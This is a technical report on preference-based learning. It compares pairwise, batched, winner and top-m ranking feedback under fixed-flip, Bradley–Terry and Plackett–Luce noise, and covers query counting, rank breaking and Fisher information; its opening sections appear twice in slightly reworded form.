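# Batched comparisons and top-m rankings: how many preference queries each feedback scheme needs

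## What a preference query returns and how queries are counted

Preference-based learning is the search for a good option when nobody can or will score the options numerically. An algorithm, called the learner, shows some options to a labeller, who may be a person or a language model, and the labeller reports which is better. Opticians work this way when they swap lenses and ask "better or worse?" *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) gives this example and the fitting of hearing aids. Recommender systems and drug trials are other examples. To train language models, people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns from the comparisons what to reward.

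The answer to a single pairwise comparison gives the learner very little information, so it needs many of them, and many researchers have studied how to reduce that number. The learner can send many comparisons at once, or show more than two options and ask the labeller to rank them. Whether either approach saves anything depends on what kinds of errors the labeller makes and on what we count.

Nearly all of this work makes the substantial assumption that each option has a utility, a number that is higher for better options. The labeller's answers depend on these utilities, which the learner never sees. (Papers on optimisation usually write f for a cost to be minimised, so utility is −f.) *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) gives three functions of a point in the plane: its distance from the origin, the logarithm of one plus that distance, and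 a function that equals this logarithm up to distance one and then jumps to the distance itself. All three order every pair of points the same way, so a labeller who never errs would answer identically under each, and no number of comparisons could reveal which function is the true one.

### Four kinds of answer

In this example, V, W, X, Y and Z are five draft answers to one question, listed in their true order from best to worst.

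A pairwise comparison shows a labeller two items, say W and Y, and returns the preferred one. A batch is a set of B pairwise comparisons that the learner fixes in advance, for instance V against W, X against Y and V against Z, with B = 3. Three labellers can then answer at the same time, but the learner has to choose the third question before it has the answer to the first. Saha, Feldman and colleagues (2023) study batches in *Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences* because many systems cannot update after every answer, for reasons such as communication delays.

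In winner feedback, the labeller sees k options and returns only the best. A labeller who sees all five drafts and makes no mistake returns V, which shows that V beats the other four but not whether W beats X. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used this form with k = 4 because a labeller who has already read a long prompt may as well judge four responses to it as two.

A top-m ranking shows k options and returns the best m in order. With k = 5 and m = 3 the answer is V, W, X, which settles every pair except Y against Z. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, treat the other forms as its two ends: m = 1 is winner feedback, and m = k is a full ranking. (A top-four ranking of five drafts already amounts to a full one, since only one draft remains for last place.)

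### How the labeller errs

The simpler of the two usual noise models is sign feedback with a fixed flip probability ν. For any two options i and j, where i has the higher utility,

$$P(\text{labeller prefers } i) = 1-\nu, \qquad 0 \le \nu < \tfrac12 .$$

The chance of a mistake is the same for V against Z, the easiest pair, as for V against W, so a known number of repeats removes the noise. At ν = 0.1, three independent answers to the same question give the right majority with probability 0.97, however close the two options are. In general, the number of repeats grows as 1/(½ − ν)². Saha and colleagues give it as 1/ν² in their remark on this method, which would mean that noisier labellers need fewer repeats, but the bounds that follow use the correct factor. A person who answers the same question three times in a row will probably give the same answer each time, so in practice independent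 answers have to come from different people.

The same paper extends the model to winner feedback, where the labeller returns the true best of the k options with probability 1 − ν, regardless of k. The paper does not specify which of the other options the labeller returns otherwise.

In the Bradley–Terry model the chance of a mistake depends on the difference in utility:

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{u(i)}}{e^{u(i)}+e^{u(j)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(i)-u(j))}} .$$

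Suppose the five drafts, V to Z, have exponentiated utilities 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so that utility falls by about 0.69 with each step down the list. Then V beats Z with probability 16/17, or 0.94, and beats W with probability 16/24, or 0.67. If W's utility were only 0.1 below V's, V would beat W with probability 0.525, and a majority vote would need roughly 1,100 independent answers to be right 95 per cent of the time, compared with about two dozen at the original distance. Under this model, separating two nearly equal options takes many queries, but confusing them does little harm, which is why most guarantees are only for finding an option that is nearly the best.

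The Plackett–Luce model extends this to larger sets. The labeller fills the places one at a time, and each time picks among the options that remain with probability proportional to the exponential of utility. For a set S of k options and a top-m ranking σ₁, …, σₘ,

$$P(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_m \mid S)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\frac{e^{u(\sigma_j)}}{\sum_{i\in S\setminus\{\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{j-1}\}}e^{u(i)}} .$$

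Show the labeller V, W and X. The chance of the correct order V, W, X is

$$\frac{16}{16+8+4}\times\frac{8}{8+4}\times\frac{4}{4}=\frac{8}{21}\approx 0.38 .$$

The order W, V, X has probability 0.23, and X, W, V, the exact reverse of the correct order, has probability of about 0.05. Longer rankings are more likely to contain an error, and the labeller puts all five drafts in the right order only about one time in ten. V is also less likely to come first in a larger set, with probability 16/31, or 0.52, among all five drafts, against 0.67 when W is the only rival. In the fixed-flip model, by contrast, the size of the set makes no difference. V is still twice as likely as W to come first in any set that contains both, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Saha and Gopalan discuss.

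Jamieson and colleagues cover both kinds of noise with one condition. The labeller must be right with probability at least

$$\tfrac12+\min\{c_0,\ \mu\,|\Delta|^{\kappa-1}\},$$

where Δ is the difference in value between the two options and c₀, μ and κ are constants. At κ = 1 the advantage over guessing does not depend on Δ, as with sign feedback. At κ = 2 it shrinks in proportion to Δ, and Bradley–Terry belongs here, because for small differences its advantage is close to Δ/4.

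For smooth, strongly convex functions (bowl-shaped, with curvature bounded above and below) of d variables, their lower bounds imply that the number of comparisons any method needs to come within ε of the minimum depends heavily on the exponent κ. It is on the order of d·log(1/ε) when κ = 1 and d/ε² when κ = 2. Tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the first figure and multiplies the second by a hundred. *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2022) gives an algorithm whose upper bound has the same 1/ε² dependence, for a broad class of noise models that includes the logistic one. So when one paper proves a rate for rankings under sign feedback and another proves a slower rate for pairs under Bradley–Terry, the difference may come entirely from the noise model rather than from the use of rankings.

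### What counts as close to the best

The suboptimality gap is the utility of the best available option minus the utility of the option the learner finally chooses. Among the five drafts, returning W gives a gap of 0.69 and returning X gives a gap of 1.39. "Within ε with probability 1 − δ" means that over many runs of the whole procedure, the gap would be at most ε in at least a fraction 1 − δ of them. With ε = 0.7 and δ = 0.05, the learner must return V or W in at least 95% of runs. The allowance δ applies to the final choice and is unrelated to ν, the probability that a single answer is flipped.

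Papers do not all measure the same gap, and an ε from one is not an ε from another.

- Saha and colleagues, in the multiway paper, bound the expected gap in function value. An expected gap of εδ is enough to guarantee a gap of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, by Markov's inequality, but at δ = 0.05 that crude route means an average twenty times smaller than the target.
- Saha and Gopalan measure ε as a probability: an item qualifies if it would beat the best item with probability above ½ − ε. W beats V one time in three, so W qualifies once ε exceeds 1/6. When ε is small, the rule tolerates a difference in utility of about 4ε.
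- Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, average over prompts. Their gap is the expected reward of the best answer to a random prompt minus the expected reward of the answer the learned policy gives.
- Scheinberg and Xiong, who refuse to assume a utility at all, measure distance in the space of options, from the best points to the nearest point that the labeller would rate equal to the learner's choice.

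### Four things to count

A round is one cycle in which the learner sends queries, receives the answers and decides what to ask next. A query is one question to a labeller, however many options it shows. A derived pair is a pairwise preference that the learner infers from a winner or a ranking without asking for it separately. Items read is the total number of options that labellers must examine, including repeats. Three ways of collecting twelve preferences compare as follows.

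| Scheme | Rounds | Queries | Derived pairs | Items read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 separate pairs, one after another | 12 | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| One batch of 12 pairs | 1 | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| Two full rankings of four items | 1 or 2 | 2 | 12 | 8 |

The two rankings take one round if the learner sends them together and two if it waits for the first answer before composing the second. Each ranking yields six derived pairs, so every row ends with twelve pairwise preferences, though some may be repeats. Five drafts form only ten pairs. Twelve separate questions can cover all ten and repeat two. Two rankings of four drafts, such as V, W, X, Y and then W, X, Y, Z, cover nine pairs, repeating three and never comparing V with Z. If the answers are consistent, the learner can often infer the missing preference, since V must rank above Z if V ranks above W and W ranks above Z. With noisy answers, that inference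 is no more reliable than the less reliable of the two preferences behind it.

A scheme can do better on one count and worse on another. Suppose the labeller is perfect and the task is to find the best of the five drafts. A knockout, in which each winner meets the next draft, takes four pairwise queries in four rounds, and the labeller reads eight items. To finish in a single round of pairwise queries, the learner has to ask all ten, because any pair it leaves out might be the top two, and the labeller reads twenty items. The single round is the better choice for someone who waits a day for each reply, but not for someone who pays labellers by the question.

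The counts disagree in the same way for larger sets. In *BlitzRank* (Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela, 2026), language models ranked documents in windows of k until the ten best of a hundred were settled. On a test set of 43 searches, with GPT-4.1 as the labeller, windows of twenty needed 6.6 rounds on average, about half the 13.4 needed with windows of ten. But if each round held one full window, the model read almost the same number of documents either way, 132 (6.6 × 20) with the larger window and 134 (13.4 × 10) with the smaller. Input tokens across the paper's 14 collections were also close, at about 40,000 and 42,000 per search.

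Counting derived pairs gives the largest totals. InstructGPT, the language model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), learned from rankings of four to nine answers per prompt. Each training update used a batch of 64 prompts, which could hold up to 2,304 comparisons. At that maximum, labellers had ranked 576 answers in 64 queries rather than judging 2,304 pairs separately. Pairs from the same prompt are also highly correlated, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, so the number of pairs doesn't measure how much information the batch contains.

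In theoretical papers, the ambiguity is usually in what T counts. Saha and Gopalan count decision rounds, each of which plays one subset, so a ranking of fifty items counts the same as a comparison of one pair. In the multiway paper by Saha and colleagues, T is called the number of queries but increases by one per round. Each round of the batched algorithm makes B comparisons plus one more, between the new point and the best point so far, so with B = 12 each unit of T covers thirteen comparisons. The theorem gives the total as 2T, which is consistent only if a whole batch counts as one query.

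### Notation

Here, n is the number of items in the list, k is the number shown in one query, m is the number of top places returned, and B is the number of pairs in a batch. For continuous problems and reward models, d is the number of dimensions. The target gap is ε, the allowed failure probability is δ, and the number of rounds is T.

Published papers use these letters differently, and the meaning of m varies most. It can be the size of a batch, the size of the set shown or the number of places returned.

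| Source | Items shown in one query | Places returned | Pairs in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed notation | k | m | B |
| Saha and colleagues (multiway paper) | m | 1 | m |
| Saha and Gopalan | k | m | none |
| Tang and colleagues | m | k | none |
| Lee and colleagues | up to K | all | none |
| Agrawal and colleagues | k | all | none |

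## What a preference query returns and how queries are counted

Preference-based learning is a way to find a good option when nobody can or will score each one. An algorithm, called the learner, picks some options and shows them to a labeller, which may be a person or a language model, and the labeller reports which is better. Opticians work this way when they swap lenses and ask "better or worse?" *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) gives this example along with the fitting of hearing aids. Recommender systems and drug trials are other examples. In the training of language models, people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns what to reward from those comparisons.

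The answer to a single comparison between two options carries very little information, so the learner needs many of them, and much research looks for ways to use fewer. The learner can send many questions at once, or show more than two options and ask for a ranking. Whether either approach reduces the count depends on what kind of errors the labeller makes and on what is being counted.

Nearly all of this work assumes that each option has a utility, a number that is higher for better options. The labeller's answers depend on these utilities, which the learner never sees. (Papers on optimisation usually write f for a cost to be minimised; utility is then −f.) This is a substantial assumption. Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, give three functions of a point in the plane: its distance from the origin, the logarithm of one plus that distance,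 and a function that equals the second up to distance one and then jumps to the first. All three rank every pair of points the same way. A labeller who never errs would therefore give the same answers under each, and no number of comparisons could reveal which function is the true one.

### Four kinds of answer

Suppose one question has five draft answers, V, W, X, Y and Z, listed in their true order from best to worst.

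A pairwise comparison shows two options, say W and Y, and returns the preferred one. A batch is a set of B pairwise comparisons that the learner chooses in advance, for instance V against W, X against Y and V against Z, with B = 3. Three labellers can then answer at the same time, but the learner has to choose the third comparison before seeing the result of the first. Saha, Feldman and colleagues (2023) study batches in *Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences* because many systems cannot update after every answer, for example because of communication delays.

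In winner feedback, the labeller sees k options and reports only the best. Shown all five drafts, a labeller who makes no mistake picks V, which establishes that V beats the other four but not how W compares with X. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used this form with k = 4. The stated reason was that showing more options spreads out the effort of reading and understanding the prompt.

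A top-m ranking shows k options and returns the best m in order. With k = 5 and m = 3 the answer is V, W, X, which settles every pair except Y against Z. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, treat the other forms as its two ends: m = 1 is winner feedback, and m = k is a full ranking. (A top-four ranking of five drafts already amounts to a full one, since only one draft remains for last place.)

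### How the labeller errs

The simpler of the two usual noise models is sign feedback with a fixed flip probability ν. For any two options i and j, where i has the higher utility,

$$P(\text{labeller prefers } i) = 1-\nu, \qquad 0 \le \nu < \tfrac12 .$$

The chance of a mistake is the same for V against Z, the easiest pair, as for V against W, so we can calculate how many repeats are needed to remove the noise without knowing how close the two options are. At ν = 0.1, three independent answers to the same question give the right majority with probability 0.97. In general, the number of repeats grows as 1/(½ − ν)². Saha and colleagues give it as 1/ν² in their remark describing this method, which would mean that noisier labellers need fewer repeats, but the bounds that follow use the correct factor. A person who answers the same question three times in a row will probably give the same answer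 each time, so in practice independent answers have to come from different people.

The same paper extends the model to winner feedback, where the labeller returns the true best of the k options with probability 1 − ν, regardless of k. The paper does not specify which of the other options the labeller returns when it errs.

In the Bradley–Terry model the chance of a mistake depends on the difference in utility:

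$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{u(i)}}{e^{u(i)}+e^{u(j)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(i)-u(j))}} .$$

Suppose the five drafts have exponentiated utilities 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so that utility falls by about 0.69 with each step down the list. Then V beats Z with probability 16/17, or 0.94, and beats W with probability 16/24, or 0.67. If W's utility were only 0.1 below V's, V would beat W with probability 0.525, and a majority vote would need roughly 1,100 independent answers to be right 95 per cent of the time, compared with about two dozen at the original gap. Under this model, two nearly equal options take many queries to separate, but confusing them does little harm, which is a good reason to require only an option that is nearly the best.

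The Plackett–Luce model extends this to larger sets. The labeller fills the places one at a time, and each time picks among the options that remain with probability proportional to the exponential of utility. For a set S of k options and a top-m ranking σ₁, …, σₘ,

$$P(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_m \mid S)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\frac{e^{u(\sigma_j)}}{\sum_{i\in S\setminus\{\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{j-1}\}}e^{u(i)}} .$$

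Show the labeller V, W and X. The chance of the correct order V, W, X is

$$\frac{16}{16+8+4}\times\frac{8}{8+4}\times\frac{4}{4}=\frac{8}{21}\approx 0.38 .$$

The order W, V, X has probability 0.23, and the reverse, X, W, V, about 0.05. Longer rankings are more likely to contain an error, and the labeller puts all five drafts in the right order only about one time in ten. The winner also becomes less reliable as the set grows, since V comes first among all five with probability 16/31, or 0.52, against 0.67 when W is the only rival. In the fixed-flip model, the size of the set makes no difference. Under Plackett–Luce, V is still twice as likely as W to come first in any set that contains both. Saha and Gopalan discuss this property, which is usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

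Jamieson and colleagues cover both kinds of noise with one condition. The labeller must be right with probability at least

$$\tfrac12+\min\{c_0,\ \mu\,|\Delta|^{\kappa-1}\},$$

where Δ is the difference in value between the two options and c₀, μ and κ are constants. At κ = 1 the advantage over guessing does not depend on Δ, as with sign feedback. At κ = 2 it shrinks in proportion to Δ, and Bradley–Terry belongs here, because for small differences its advantage is close to Δ/4.

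The exponent κ strongly affects how many comparisons are needed. For smooth, strongly convex functions of d variables, which are bowl-shaped with limits on how flat or sharp the bowl may be, the lower bounds in the same paper imply that any method needs on the order of d·log(1/ε) comparisons to come within ε of the minimum when κ = 1, and d/ε² when κ = 2. Tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the first figure and multiplies the second by a hundred. *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2022) gives an algorithm whose upper bound has the same 1/ε² dependence, for a broad class of noise models that includes the logistic one. So when one paper proves a rate for rankings under sign feedback and another proves a slower rate for pairs under Bradley–Terry, the feedback model alone may explain the difference.

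### What counts as close to the best

The suboptimality gap is the utility of the best available option minus the utility of the one the learner finally chooses. Among the five drafts, a learner that returns W has a gap of 0.69 and one that returns X has a gap of 1.39. "Within ε with probability 1 − δ" means that, over many runs of the whole procedure, the gap would be at most ε in at least a fraction 1 − δ of them. With ε = 0.7 and δ = 0.05, the learner must end on V or W in at least 95% of runs. The allowance δ applies to the final choice and is separate from the flip probability ν, which applies to single answers.

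Papers do not all measure the same gap, and an ε from one is not an ε from another.

- Saha and colleagues, in the multiway paper, bound the expected gap in function value. An expected gap of εδ is enough to guarantee a gap of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, by Markov's inequality, but at δ = 0.05 that crude route means an average twenty times smaller than the target.
- Saha and Gopalan measure ε as a probability: an item qualifies if it would beat the best item with probability above ½ − ε. W beats V one time in three, so W qualifies once ε exceeds 1/6. When ε is small, the rule tolerates a difference in utility of about 4ε.
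- Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, average over prompts. Their gap is the expected reward of the best answer to a random prompt minus the expected reward of the answer the learned policy gives.
- Scheinberg and Xiong, who do without a utility function altogether, measure distance in the space of options, from the best points to the nearest point that the labeller would rate equal to the learner's choice.

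### Four things to count

A round is one cycle in which the learner sends queries, receives the answers and selects the next queries. A query is one question to a labeller, however many options it shows. A derived pair is a pairwise preference that the learner infers from a winner or a ranking without asking for it separately. Items read is the total number of options that labellers must examine, including repeats. Three ways of collecting twelve preferences compare as follows.

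| Scheme | Rounds | Queries | Derived pairs | Items read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 separate pairs, one after another | 12 | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| One batch of 12 pairs | 1 | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| Two full rankings of four items | 1 or 2 | 2 | 12 | 8 |

The rankings take one round if the learner sends them together and two if it waits for the first before composing the second. Each ranking yields six derived pairs, so every row ends with twelve pairwise preferences, though not necessarily twelve different ones. Five drafts form only ten pairs, so twelve separate questions can cover all ten and repeat two. Two rankings of four drafts, such as one of V, W, X, Y and one of W, X, Y, Z, cover nine pairs. They repeat three and never compare V with Z. If the answers are consistent, the learner can often infer the missing preference. For example, if V ranks above W and W above Z, then V ranks above Z. With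 noisy answers, an error in either comparison can make that inference wrong.

A scheme that lowers one count can raise another. Suppose the labeller makes no mistakes and the task is to find the best of the five drafts. A knockout, in which each winner meets the next draft, takes four pairwise queries in four rounds, and the labeller reads eight items. To finish in a single round of pairs, the learner has to ask all ten queries, because any pair it leaves out might be the top two, and the labeller then reads twenty items. Someone who pays labellers by the question would prefer the knockout, but someone who waits a day for each round of replies would prefer the single round.

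Larger sets produce the same kind of disagreement between counts. In *BlitzRank* (Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela, 2026), language models ranked documents in windows of k until the answers determined the ten best of a hundred. On a test set of 43 searches, with GPT-4.1 as the labeller, windows of twenty took 6.6 rounds on average and windows of ten took 13.4. The larger window took about half as many rounds, but the model read about the same number of documents, 132 (6.6 × 20) compared with 134 (13.4 × 10), if each round held one full window. Input token use was also similar across the paper's 14 collections, at about 40,000 and 42,000 tokens per search.

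Counting derived pairs gives the largest totals. InstructGPT, the language model that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced, learned from rankings of four to nine answers per prompt. Each training update in that paper used a batch of 64 prompts, which could hold up to 2,304 comparisons. At that maximum, labellers had answered 64 queries and read 576 answers, rather than making 2,304 separate judgments. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that pairs from the same prompt are also highly correlated, so 2,304 doesn't measure the amount of information in the batch either.

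In theoretical papers, confusion about query counts usually comes from what T counts. Saha and Gopalan count decision rounds, each of which plays one subset, so a ranking of fifty items counts the same as a comparison of a single pair. In the multiway paper by Saha and colleagues, T is called the number of queries but increases by one per round, and each round of the batched algorithm contains B comparisons plus one between the new point and the best point so far. With B = 12, that makes thirteen comparisons for each unit of T. The theorem gives the total as 2T, which is correct only if a whole batch counts as one query.

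### Notation

Here, n is the number of items in the list, k is the number shown in one query, m is the number of top places returned, and B is the number of pairs in a batch. For continuous problems and reward models, d is the number of dimensions. The target gap is ε, the allowed failure probability is δ, and the number of rounds is T.

Published papers use these letters differently, and m varies the most. It can mean the size of a batch, the size of the set shown or the number of places returned. Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, swap k and m relative to this report, so their (5, 3)-ranking oracle shows m = 5 points and returns the best k = 3. In *BlitzRank*, m is the number of top items the whole search must find, while each query returns the order of everything shown. Jamieson and colleagues write n for the dimension.

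| Source | Items shown in one query | Places returned | Pairs in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed notation | k | m | B |
| Saha and colleagues (multiway paper) | m | 1 | m |
| Saha and Gopalan | k | m | none |
| Tang and colleagues | m | k | none |
| Lee and colleagues | up to K | all | none |
| Agrawal and colleagues | k | all | none |

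## Turning a ranking into pairwise comparisons

Many learning algorithms accept only pairwise preferences. To use a winner or a ranking with one of them, the learner must first convert it into pairs, a step known as rank breaking. The learner records a win for the first-placed item over every other item shown, then a win for the second-placed item over everything except the first, and so on down to place m. The other k − m items yield no pairs among themselves, because the labeller did not order them.

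Suppose a labeller returns V and then W as the top two of the five drafts. First place gives four pairs (V over W, X, Y and Z) and second place gives three (W over X, Y and Z). In general, the number of derived pairs is the number of all possible pairs minus the number among the unranked items:

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}-\frac{(k-m)(k-m-1)}{2}.$$

Ranking the top m = 2 of k = 5 items yields 10 − 3 = 7 pairs, because the 3 pairs among the unranked items stay undecided. Choosing only a winner from k items yields k − 1 pairs, and a full ranking yields k(k − 1)/2, or 6 pairs for four items and 36 for nine. Those 36 pairs carry heavily overlapping information. When the nine items are about equally good, a full ranking is worth about 12 separate comparisons.

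### Two losses for one ranking

To fit utilities to a ranking, the learner minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the labeller's answer. The Plackett–Luce loss uses the probability of the whole ranking σ₁, …, σₖ:

$$\ell_{\text{PL}}=-\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{e^{u(\sigma_j)}}{\sum_{i=j}^{k}e^{u(\sigma_i)}} .$$

The rank-breaking loss treats every derived pair as a separate Bradley–Terry comparison and adds up the terms:

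$$\ell_{\text{RB}}=-\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\sum_{i=j+1}^{k}\log\frac{e^{u(\sigma_j)}}{e^{u(\sigma_j)}+e^{u(\sigma_i)}} .$$

For a top-m ranking with m < k, the sum over j stops at m in both formulas.

Take the ranking V, W, X, with the exponentiated utilities 16, 8 and 4 from the running example. The two losses are

$$\ell_{\text{PL}}=-\log\frac{16}{28}-\log\frac{8}{12}\approx 0.965,$$

$$\ell_{\text{RB}}=-\log\frac{16}{24}-\log\frac{16}{20}-\log\frac{8}{12}\approx 1.034 .$$

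The totals are not comparable, since the Plackett–Luce loss has two terms and the rank-breaking loss has three. The useful comparison is how each loss changes the learner's estimates. If the learner starts with all three utilities equal, one gradient step on the Plackett–Luce loss raises V by 2/3, raises W by 1/6 and lowers X by 5/6, all multiplied by the step size. A step on the rank-breaking loss raises V by 1, leaves W unchanged and lowers X by 1, with the same multiplier. The Plackett–Luce step raises W because the choice of V from all three items lowers W by 1/3, while the choice of W over X raises it by 1/2. Under rank breaking, W's loss to V and its win over X have equal weight, so they cancel.

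### Why the conversion is valid under Plackett–Luce

Rank breaking relies on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Saha and Gopalan prove in one line for Plackett–Luce. The probabilities that V wins a set and that W wins it have the same denominator, which cancels in their ratio. Given that one of the two wins, the probability that it is V is therefore 16/24, however many other items the set contains.

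The same argument applies to rankings. At the first position in the list where either V or W appears, the odds that the labeller picks V rather than W are two to one, whatever other drafts remain. V therefore ranks above W in two thirds of full rankings, the same share as if the labeller compared only those two. With three drafts, the orders with V above W are V, W, X (0.381); V, X, W (0.190); and X, V, W (0.095), and their probabilities add up to 0.667.

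A top-m ranking omits a pair of drafts when neither is in the top m. This doesn't bias the comparison, because the rank of the higher-placed draft is independent of which of the two it is.

Saha and Gopalan also show that the result still holds when the learner uses earlier winners to decide which sets to show next. Suppose V and W together have won at least v of the queries in which both appeared. The chance that V's share of those wins exceeds 2/3 by η or more is at most e^(−2vη²), and the same bound applies to falling short by η or more. With v = 200 and η = 0.1, the bound is about 0.02, the same as the standard bound for independent coin flips.

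### Choices of pairs that bias the estimate

A learner can save computation by dropping some of the derived pairs. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, worked out which selections of pairs give a consistent estimate, meaning one that converges on the true utilities as the number of rankings grows. They estimate an exponentiated utility for each item by requiring that the item's wins, each multiplied by the loser's value, add up to its number of losses multiplied by its own value.

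Under Plackett–Luce, the estimate is consistent if the learner keeps all pairs, all pairs that involve the top few places, or only the pairs between one chosen place and every place below it. Keeping only neighbours in the ranking (first against second, second against third, and so on) makes the estimate inconsistent unless all the utilities are equal.

The table shows the size of the bias for V, W and X by giving the odds that a learner would infer from unlimited rankings if it simply counted the pairs it kept.

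| Pairs kept | V over W | W over X | V over X |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| First place against each of the others | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Neighbours only | 1.72 | 1.84 | 2.75 |
| First against last only | 3.33 | 2.40 | 8.00 |
| Last place against each of the others | 2.73 | 2.13 | 5.82 |

The first two rows match the true odds. Two drafts are more likely to be ranked next to each other when the contest between them was close, so counting only neighbours makes the drafts look more alike than they are. Counting only first against last can be tempting because it gives one clear-cut pair per ranking, but it exaggerates the differences and doubles the odds of V over X. All five rows still put the drafts in the right order, so in this example the bias would not matter to someone who only wanted the best one. It would matter if the utilities were used as rewards, because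 the differences between them would be wrong.

Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, give the exact condition for estimates that maximise the likelihood of the pairs. The weight on a pair may depend on the winner's place in the ranking but not on the loser's. For example, first place may count double if it does so against every item below it. The learner may also weight pairs by which two items they contain, as long as the weight is the same whichever item won and the weighted pairs link all the items together.

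The last row of the table describes a labeller who names the worst of three drafts. The result may be surprising, since naming the best is harmless. The analysis in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016), which covers answers that leave some groups unordered, explains the difference. An item can supply pairs only if the answer fixes its place and identifies the items below it. The winner qualifies, but an item in last place has nothing below it, so rank breaking cannot safely use any pairs from a "worst of k" answer. The same is true of an answer that picks the best two drafts without ordering them.

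The learner can still use such answers by fitting their full Plackett–Luce probability, but this requires adding up the probabilities of all the orders that fit the answer. There are six such orders for the worst of four items and 40,320 for the worst of nine. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) proposes a compromise that compares whole groups of items with one another, because reducing such data to pairs loses significant accuracy. A winner or an ordered top-m list avoids this difficulty because its Plackett–Luce loss is easy to compute directly.

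### When Plackett–Luce is the wrong model

Near-copies are the standard counterexample to independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a labeller likes drafts P and Q equally, and the learner adds Q′, which is Q with one comma moved. The labeller will probably still choose P half the time and split the other half between Q and Q′, whereas Plackett–Luce would give each draft a one-in-three chance. A learner that converts each choice into pairwise wins over the other two drafts will conclude that P beats Q at odds of two to one, even though the labeller would choose each equally often if shown only P and Q.

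Full rankings avoid this particular error because they give the learner every pair, whatever the outcome. If the labeller places P above both copies half the time and below both the other half, P ranks above Q in half the rankings, which is correct.

Zhao and Xia prove that under Gaussian noise, the main alternative to Plackett–Luce, rank breaking is consistent only if it keeps all pairs from a full ranking and weights them equally, even when the learner fits the correct Gaussian formula to each pair. Winners and top-m lists, which rank breaking handles without bias under Plackett–Luce, give biased pairs under Gaussian noise. Someone who doubts the Plackett–Luce model therefore has a reason to ask for full rankings and weight all pairs equally.

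Azari Soufiani and colleagues tested their method on real rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Using all pairs had been about as accurate as fitting the Plackett–Luce likelihood on simulated data, but it did worse on the sushi data. They attribute this mainly to Plackett–Luce fitting those rankings poorly. They had no true utilities to compare with, so they used the Plackett–Luce estimate from all 5,000 rankings as the standard, which favours the likelihood method. The experiment shows that two methods that agree when the model is right can disagree when it is wrong, but it doesn't show which came closer to people's preferences.

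### How many independent pairs an answer is worth

Three separate comparisons among V, W and X have eight possible outcomes. A ranking has only six, because it cannot contain a cycle such as V over W, W over X and X over V. Once the learner knows that V ranks above W and W above X, the third pair adds no information. Pairs that share an item are dependent even when neither result determines the other. If the three drafts are equally good, V beats X half the time overall but two thirds of the time in rankings where V beats W, so the correlation between the two results is 1/3.

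Fisher information measures how strongly an answer constrains the utilities, so it can quantify what remains after this overlap. With many answers, the variance of the best estimate is the inverse of the total information. The calculation is simple when all the options have equal utility, which is also a useful case because close comparisons take the most queries.

Plackett–Luce treats a ranking as a series of choices. Consider one choice from r remaining items, each with probability 1/r. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − 1/r for the chosen item and −1/r for each of the others. Its expected squared length, which is the total information in the choice, is

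$$\left(1-\frac1r\right)^2+(r-1)\frac{1}{r^2}=1-\frac1r .$$

For a pairwise comparison, r = 2 and the information is 1/2, so one choice from r items is worth 2(1 − 1/r) comparisons. A single number is enough to relate the two schemes because the items are interchangeable, so a choice from r items and separate comparisons drawn evenly from the same set both spread their information evenly over the differences between items.

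Winner feedback is one choice from k items, so it is worth

$$2\left(1-\frac1k\right)$$

pairs, or 1.5 pairs when k = 4. At equal utilities it can never reach two pairs, no matter how many options the labeller reads. (When one option is far better than the rest, winners from large sets can save much more, as Saha and Gopalan (2019) show in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*.)

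In a top-m ranking the labeller makes m choices, from k items, then k − 1, and so on. The information adds up across the choices, for a total of

$$2\sum_{j=0}^{m-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{k-j}\right)$$

pairs. If k is much larger than m, this is close to 2m. The top three of twenty items, for instance, are worth 5.7 pairs, although they yield 54 derived pairs. In a full ranking the choices run all the way down to the last two items, and the sum becomes

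$$2(k-H_k),\qquad H_k=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1k .$$

This gives 3.8 pairs for four items and 12.3 for nine. The factor k − H_k also appears in the lower bound on estimation error in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014).

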